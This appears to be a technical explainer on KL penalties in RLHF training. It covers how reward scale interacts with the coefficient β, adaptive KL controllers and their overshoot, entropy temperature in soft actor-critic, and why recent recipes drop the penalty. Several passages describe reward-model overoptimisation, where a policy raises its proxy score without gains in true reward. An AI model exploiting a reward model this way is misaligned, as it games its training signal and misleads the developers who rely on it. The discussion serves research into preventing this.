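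When a developer adds reward models together, changing β can't correct for a change in the scale of only one of them, just as it can't with a length penalty. In the same experiments, the best raw combination with PPO for policies meant to be both helpful and harmless was 0.6 times the helpfulness score plus 0.4 times the harmlessness score. If a developer replaced the harmlessness model with one whose scores had three times the spread, harmlessness would dominate the sum. To restore the balance, the developer would have to divide the new model's scores by three before adding them.

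### Equal divergence and unequal reliability

Keeping the KL divergence the same makes sense only if the new reward model is about as reliable as the old one at that divergence. In the earlier illustration of Gao's law, gold reward peaked at 106 nats with the better reward model and at 20 nats with the worse one. If both policies go to 80 nats, gold reward is 1.53 with the better model and 0.55 with the worse one, down from its peak of 0.90.

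Razin and colleagues likewise found that policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true reward at a lower KL divergence. They also compared four published reward models on a common total scale. The model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a test of accuracy on preference pairs, had the largest variance within prompts for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score, but these didn't carry over to the true reward. At equal β, standardising by total variance would therefore give the least accurate model the weakest penalty. Dividing by the spread within prompts would give it the same penalty as the others, which may still be too weak.

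A short pilot isn't enough to determine how far to trust a new reward model. In the runs where Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave all the edited reward models the same spread, a forecast made before training correctly ranked them by how much they would widen the gap between proxy and gold reward over the first 30 steps. By step 200, the order had largely reversed. Reversal isn't inevitable, since three replacement models that were trained on more data or built on a different base model, rather than edited, kept their order throughout. But a developer who switches to a weaker reward model should start with a smaller KL budget than before, and increase it only if gold scores or human ratings are still rising when the policy reaches that limit.

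## What happens to reward scale when β is adjusted during training?

A developer who has chosen a KL budget can let an adaptive KL controller set β. The controller measures the policy's divergence during training, raises β when the divergence is above a target and lowers it when it is below. If the controller holds the divergence at the target, the reward scale has no effect on the best policy. But the scale still affects training until the controller finds the right β, which takes time.

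### Why a KL target cancels the reward scale

With a target of K nats, the problem becomes

maximise E[r] subject to KL(π, π_ref) ≤ K

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies every policy's expected reward by c, so their ranking doesn't change. The KL limit doesn't depend on the reward, so the same policies satisfy it. The best policy within that limit is therefore the same at every reward scale.

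Multiplying the reward by a positive constant c does change the β that leads to this policy. If the best policy within K nats maximises E[r] − β · KL, it also maximises c · E[r] − cβ · KL, so the right coefficient for the rescaled reward is cβ. Here β is a Lagrange multiplier. It equals the extra expected reward available per nat if the developer relaxes the limit slightly, so it becomes ten times as large when the rewards do.

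In the example with three responses, the optimum at β = 1 was 0.323 nats from the reference model. If a developer made 0.323 nats the target and recorded the rewards as 0, 10 and 20 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the best policy would still have probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, but β would be 10. For Gaussian rewards, β = σ/√(2K), so a target of 8 nats always gives β = σ/4.

The setting to choose is now K, and β becomes something to measure. If a bug multiplies the rewards by ten, the KL curve will eventually look normal again, but β will settle at ten times its usual value. That makes β worth logging. (A target in nats carries over from one reward model to another, but the new model may be less reliable at that divergence.)

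A controller corrects for a change in reward scale only if the rewards on every prompt are multiplied by the same factor. Suppose two prompts have Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1, and the target is an average KL divergence of 8 nats. If the rewards on the first prompt triple, the controller raises β from 0.25 to 0.56. The average returns to 8 nats, but the KL divergence is now 14.4 nats on the first prompt and 1.6 on the second.

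Adjusting β does not change the other coefficients. If the rewards grow tenfold, InstructGPT's pretraining term and any hard-coded penalty still become ten times too weak relative to the reward.

Finally, the policy must be able to reach the target KL. In the three-response example, the optimum's KL cannot exceed 1.609 nats however large the rewards are, so a controller with a target of 2 nats would keep lowering β towards zero.

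### Ziegler's controller and its response time

The best-known controller in RLHF dates from 2019. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to compare runs that had ended at different divergences despite having the same β. After measuring the KL divergence, their controller applies two formulas:

error = (measured KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 8.8, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. From 9.6 nats upward, the error is capped at 0.2, so β rises by only 2% even at 80 nats.

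The controller needs at least 117 updates to offset a tenfold jump in the reward scale, because 1.02¹¹⁶ is just under 10 and 1.02¹¹⁷ is just over it. The style experiments used 2 million responses in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches. With one update per batch, the correction takes at least 6% of the run, or about 120,000 responses. The summarisation experiments used batches of 512, which would halve that share.

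The penalty is too weak throughout this period. Suppose the rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and a controller with a target of 8 nats has settled at β = 0.25. The rewards then become ten times as large. The table shows where the optimum would be if β rose by 2% at every update.

| Updates at the full rate | β | KL at the optimum, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 800 |
| 35 | 0.50 | 200 |
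| 70 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 117 | 2.54 | 7.8 |

The policy wouldn't get close to 800 nats in so few updates, but it would keep moving away from the reference model during most of them. The actual delay is also longer than 117 updates. The divergence is still on target immediately after the jump, so β doesn't change until the policy has drifted, and it doesn't rise at the full rate until the divergence is 20% above target.

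Ziegler's team avoided such jumps by normalising the reward model after each retraining. They spaced the retrainings evenly by number of labels, and labels arrived fastest at the start, so with batches of 1,024 the first few retrainings were only about 50 batches apart. Without normalisation, the team could have replaced a reward model before the controller had adjusted to it.

With 1,024 responses per batch, noise in the measured divergence is only a weak reason to make the controller slow. For Gaussian rewards at a divergence of 8 nats, the log ratio between policy and reference probabilities has a standard deviation of 4 nats. The standard error of the batch average is therefore 0.125 nats, less than 2% of the target. With only 16 responses, it would be 1 nat, and a fast controller would often react to noise.

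*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reused the rule, generally with a gain of 0.2 instead of 0.1. At that gain, β can rise by at most 4% per update, so a tenfold increase takes at least 59 updates.

### Why the policy overshoots

Even if the reward scale never changes and the developer chose a good starting value for β, a controller can begin by moving β the wrong way. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its divergence is zero and the error is at its lower limit of −0.2. β therefore falls by 2% at every update until the divergence reaches 80% of the target. After 100 such updates, β is at 13% of its starting value.

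In a small model of training, rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and a is the tilt that the policy has reached so far. The policy's gain in reward is a and its divergence is a²/2, so the objective is a − βa²/2. Gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.04 adds 0.04 × (1 − βa) to a at each update. The target divergence is 8 nats, and β starts at 0.25, the value that would hold the policy there.

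| Approximate update | KL, in nats | β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 115 | 8 | 0.03 |
| 210 | 19 | 0.16 |
| 280 | 8 | 0.6 |

When the policy first reaches the target KL divergence of 8 nats, β is about a ninth of the value needed to keep it there. The controller raises β at its maximum rate, but the divergence climbs to 19 nats before the penalty is strong enough to reduce it. β keeps rising as long as the divergence is above 8 nats, so by the time it returns to the target, β is more than twice the value needed and the divergence falls below 8 nats. With β fixed at 0.25, the policy would have approached 8 nats slowly and never exceeded it.

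This happens because each change to β lasts until a later error reverses it. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on regularisation, Lambert points to later work by Stooke and colleagues (2020), who used full PID controllers to adjust the penalty in constrained reinforcement learning. A PID controller also responds to the size of the current error and how quickly it is changing, so it could raise β while the divergence was still approaching the target. A simpler remedy is to stop β from falling too far during the first updates.

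In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this controller to train a 125-million-parameter model with PPO on data about helpful and harmless answers, starting with a KL coefficient of 0.05. The reward rose at first but began to drop partway through, which overshoot could explain. They attribute the drop to the policy moving so far from its starting point that the KL term came to dominate the reward. Without any KL penalty, PPO reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence.

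A falling reward doesn't prove that the controller failed, because moving back along the reward–KL frontier always lowers reward. In the small model above, the gain drops from 6.2 standard deviations to 4 as the policy returns to its KL target. The harm is that the run used many updates to overshoot the target and return to it.

The experiment is also weak evidence against controllers in general. It used one random seed and compared the controller with training without a penalty, so it can't show whether a fixed β would have done better. Zhu and colleagues also saw some instability without the controller. In their larger comparison, PPO became more stable as models grew, and at 6 billion parameters it controlled the divergence slightly better than the method they proposed.

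### The same problem in robot control

Researchers working on simulated robots had met the problem of reward scale by 2018. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced an algorithm that maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the policy's actions are. The bonus is a KL penalty in another form. With N possible actions,

KL(π, uniform) = ln N − entropy of π

so rewarding entropy is the same as penalising divergence from a reference policy that picks every action equally often. The weight on the bonus, called the temperature, does the job of β.

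The first version of the soft actor-critic algorithm had no separate temperature setting, so developers adjusted the reward scale instead. When the rewards were too small, the policy stayed almost uniform and failed to use them. *Soft Actor-Critic* reports that reward scale was the only hyperparameter that needed tuning.

Later that year, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, replaced this setting with a constraint. The policy maximises reward while keeping its average entropy above a chosen minimum, and the temperature is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm learns it by gradient descent:

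new temperature = old temperature − learning rate × (entropy − minimum entropy)

If the policy becomes too predictable, the temperature rises. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted this adjustment to be automatic because reward size differs between tasks and changes as a policy improves, so no single temperature suits a whole run. They constrained the average entropy rather than the entropy in each situation, which lets the policy act predictably where one action is clearly best and more randomly elsewhere. Similarly, a KL target averaged over prompts lets a language model move further from the reference model on some prompts than on others.

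They compared the learned temperature with one tuned by hand for each simulated task, using five training runs per method. The learned version worked well on all the tasks, and they concluded that it effectively removed the need to tune the temperature. This is better evidence for adaptive control than the RLHF experiments above. However, choosing the constraint is much harder in RLHF because the reward model is only a proxy for what researchers want to improve, whereas the simulated robots' reward was the score itself.

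Written in terms of KL, their rule adds learning rate × (KL − target) to β. It settles on the same policy as Ziegler's rule, but how quickly it responds depends on the units of the reward. If the learning rate is 0.001 and KL stays 2 nats above the target, each update adds 0.002 to β. Raising β from 0.025 to 0.25 then takes about 113 updates, while raising it from 0.25 to 2.5 takes 1,125. Ziegler's rule multiplies β instead, so a tenfold rise takes at least 117 updates in either case.

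*PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converter circuits, also multiplies β. Its rule is

new β = old β × exp(α × (measured KL − target))

where α sets the speed and the KL divergence is from a frozen supervised model. The error has no clip, so a large excess produces a large correction. If α were 0.1, a policy 5 nats above its target would have its β raised by 65% in one update.

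*PowerGenie* also keeps β between a minimum and a maximum. These limits can prevent the early collapse of β, but they are in reward units, so they reintroduce some dependence on reward scale. With Gaussian rewards of standard deviation σ and a target of 8 nats, β must settle at σ/4. If the minimum is 0.1 and σ is below 0.4, the policy cannot reach its target.

### PPO's adaptive penalty limits something else

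The original PPO paper also tried an adaptive β for the penalty on divergence from the previous round's policy. Schulman and colleagues doubled β when the divergence was more than 1.5 times the target and halved it when the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5. β adjusted quickly, but the method did worse than clipping in their experiments.

*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) uses the same doubling and halving, with a default target of 0.02 nats per iteration and β kept between 0.01 and 5. This target does little to determine how far the policy ends up from the reference model. For Gaussian rewards, KL divergence grows as the square of distance, so 20 steps of 0.02 nats in the same direction move the policy 8 nats from the reference, and 100 steps move it 200 nats.

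The invariance proof also applies to this penalty, because multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies the β needed for each step by ten. However, the developer controls the speed of training rather than the final policy. A controller that adjusts β this way needs to react quickly, and it can match a tenfold increase in reward scale with only four doublings of β.

| Rule | Divergence measured from | Change in β per update | Updates to raise β tenfold |
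|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Reference model | At most 2% | At least 117 |
| *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* | Initial model | At most 4%, at a gain of 0.2 | At least 59 |
| *PowerGenie* | Frozen supervised model | Grows exponentially with the error | Depends on α and the error |
| Haarnoja and colleagues | Uniform policy, through entropy | Proportional to the error, in reward units | Depends on the reward scale |
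| Schulman and colleagues | Previous policy | Doubles or halves | 4 |

### Schedules that ignore the divergence

A developer can also plan the changes to β in advance. Lowering β over a run shifts the optimum in the same way as raising the reward scale, because the optimum depends only on the reward divided by β, but the two schedules have different shapes. In the table, β falls linearly from 0.2 to 0.02, and the third column gives the reward multiplier that would have the same effect if β stayed at 0.2.

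| Share of the run completed | β | Equivalent reward multiplier | Gaussian KL at the optimum, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.110 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 75% | 0.065 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 0.038 | 5.3 | 28 |
| 100% | 0.020 | 10.0 | 100 |

More than half of the increase in tilt strength comes in the last tenth of the run, when the policy has little time left to adjust. Lowering β by the same percentage at each step spreads the increase more evenly, with the multiplier reaching 3.2 at the halfway point and 7.9 after 90% of the run.

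Reward normalization can act as an unintended β schedule. If the code divides rewards by a running standard deviation that falls from 1 to 0.5 as the policy's responses become more alike, this doubles the reward scale, which has the same effect as halving β. A learning rate schedule, by contrast, changes how fast the policy moves but not where the optimum is.

A developer who wants the policy to move further as training goes on could schedule the KL target instead. Raising the target from 2 to 8 nats doubles the tilt strength under the Gaussian formula, whatever the scale of the rewards. The controller still has to adjust β quickly enough to follow the target.

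### What developers do now

Most developers have stopped using adaptive controllers. According to Lambert, they have returned to a small fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL term. Version 0.11.4 of TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, still contained an adaptive controller, but it was removed in a later rewrite. The open-source training code open-instruct applies a fixed coefficient of 0.05 in the loss.

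A fixed β avoids delay and overshoot, but it makes the reward scale matter again. *REBEL* lists a β of 0.05 for all five algorithms it compared, which makes sense within one experiment because every algorithm uses the same reward model.

Several recent recipes for training agents, which use tools over many steps, omit the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, started from a method with a KL term and removed the term "to accelerate RL improvement" when training on mathematics, science and code. Its formula for training agents has no KL term either. The β of 2 in the report sets how much a token's probability may differ between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, so it isn't a KL coefficient. Lambert says that Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, also use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

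GLM-5's developers still needed a way to preserve earlier abilities. They found that training for one goal after another could erode skills from previous stages, so they added a final stage in which checkpoints from those stages act as teachers. In this stage, each token's advantage is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the policy's. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this equals the negative of the policy's KL divergence from the teacher. The final stage therefore has a KL penalty but no reward, so there is no reward scale to set.

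The clearest report of a trade-off comes from TMax, a recipe for training models to work in the command line. Lambert, who helped develop it, says in the lecture that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0. He gives no figures for either effect.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) stabilized training by other means. Their runs often collapsed after 300 steps, so they used larger groups of responses, computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision and improved the isolated environments in which the model ran commands. Reducing noise from those environments could allow smooth training to 1,000 steps instead of a collapse at 300.

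Their algorithm also ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the inference and training software. This limits divergence from the model that produced the responses, rather than from the model before training. Lambert argues that the first kind of divergence is now the more urgent problem for agents. A task can take more than 20 turns, and the policy may change before a response is complete. In TMax, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5.

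The 9-billion-parameter TMax model improved at mathematics after training without a reference penalty, though its training tasks were about using a terminal. With the same tools, its score on AIME problems rose from 72.2% to 93.3%. Lambert offers a general explanation for such results. Reinforcement learning uses the policy's own responses, and research by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that this favours solutions close to the original model even without a penalty. But AIME problems have answers that are easy to check, and the score doesn't measure whether the model's writing or judgement changed.

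These recipes mostly use rewards from tests or known answers, which Lambert considers much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. *GLM-5* also warns that reward models are easier to exploit, and combines them with fixed rules and language model judges in a separate stage for general conversation. A developer who trains only against a learned reward model has much weaker grounds for setting β to zero.
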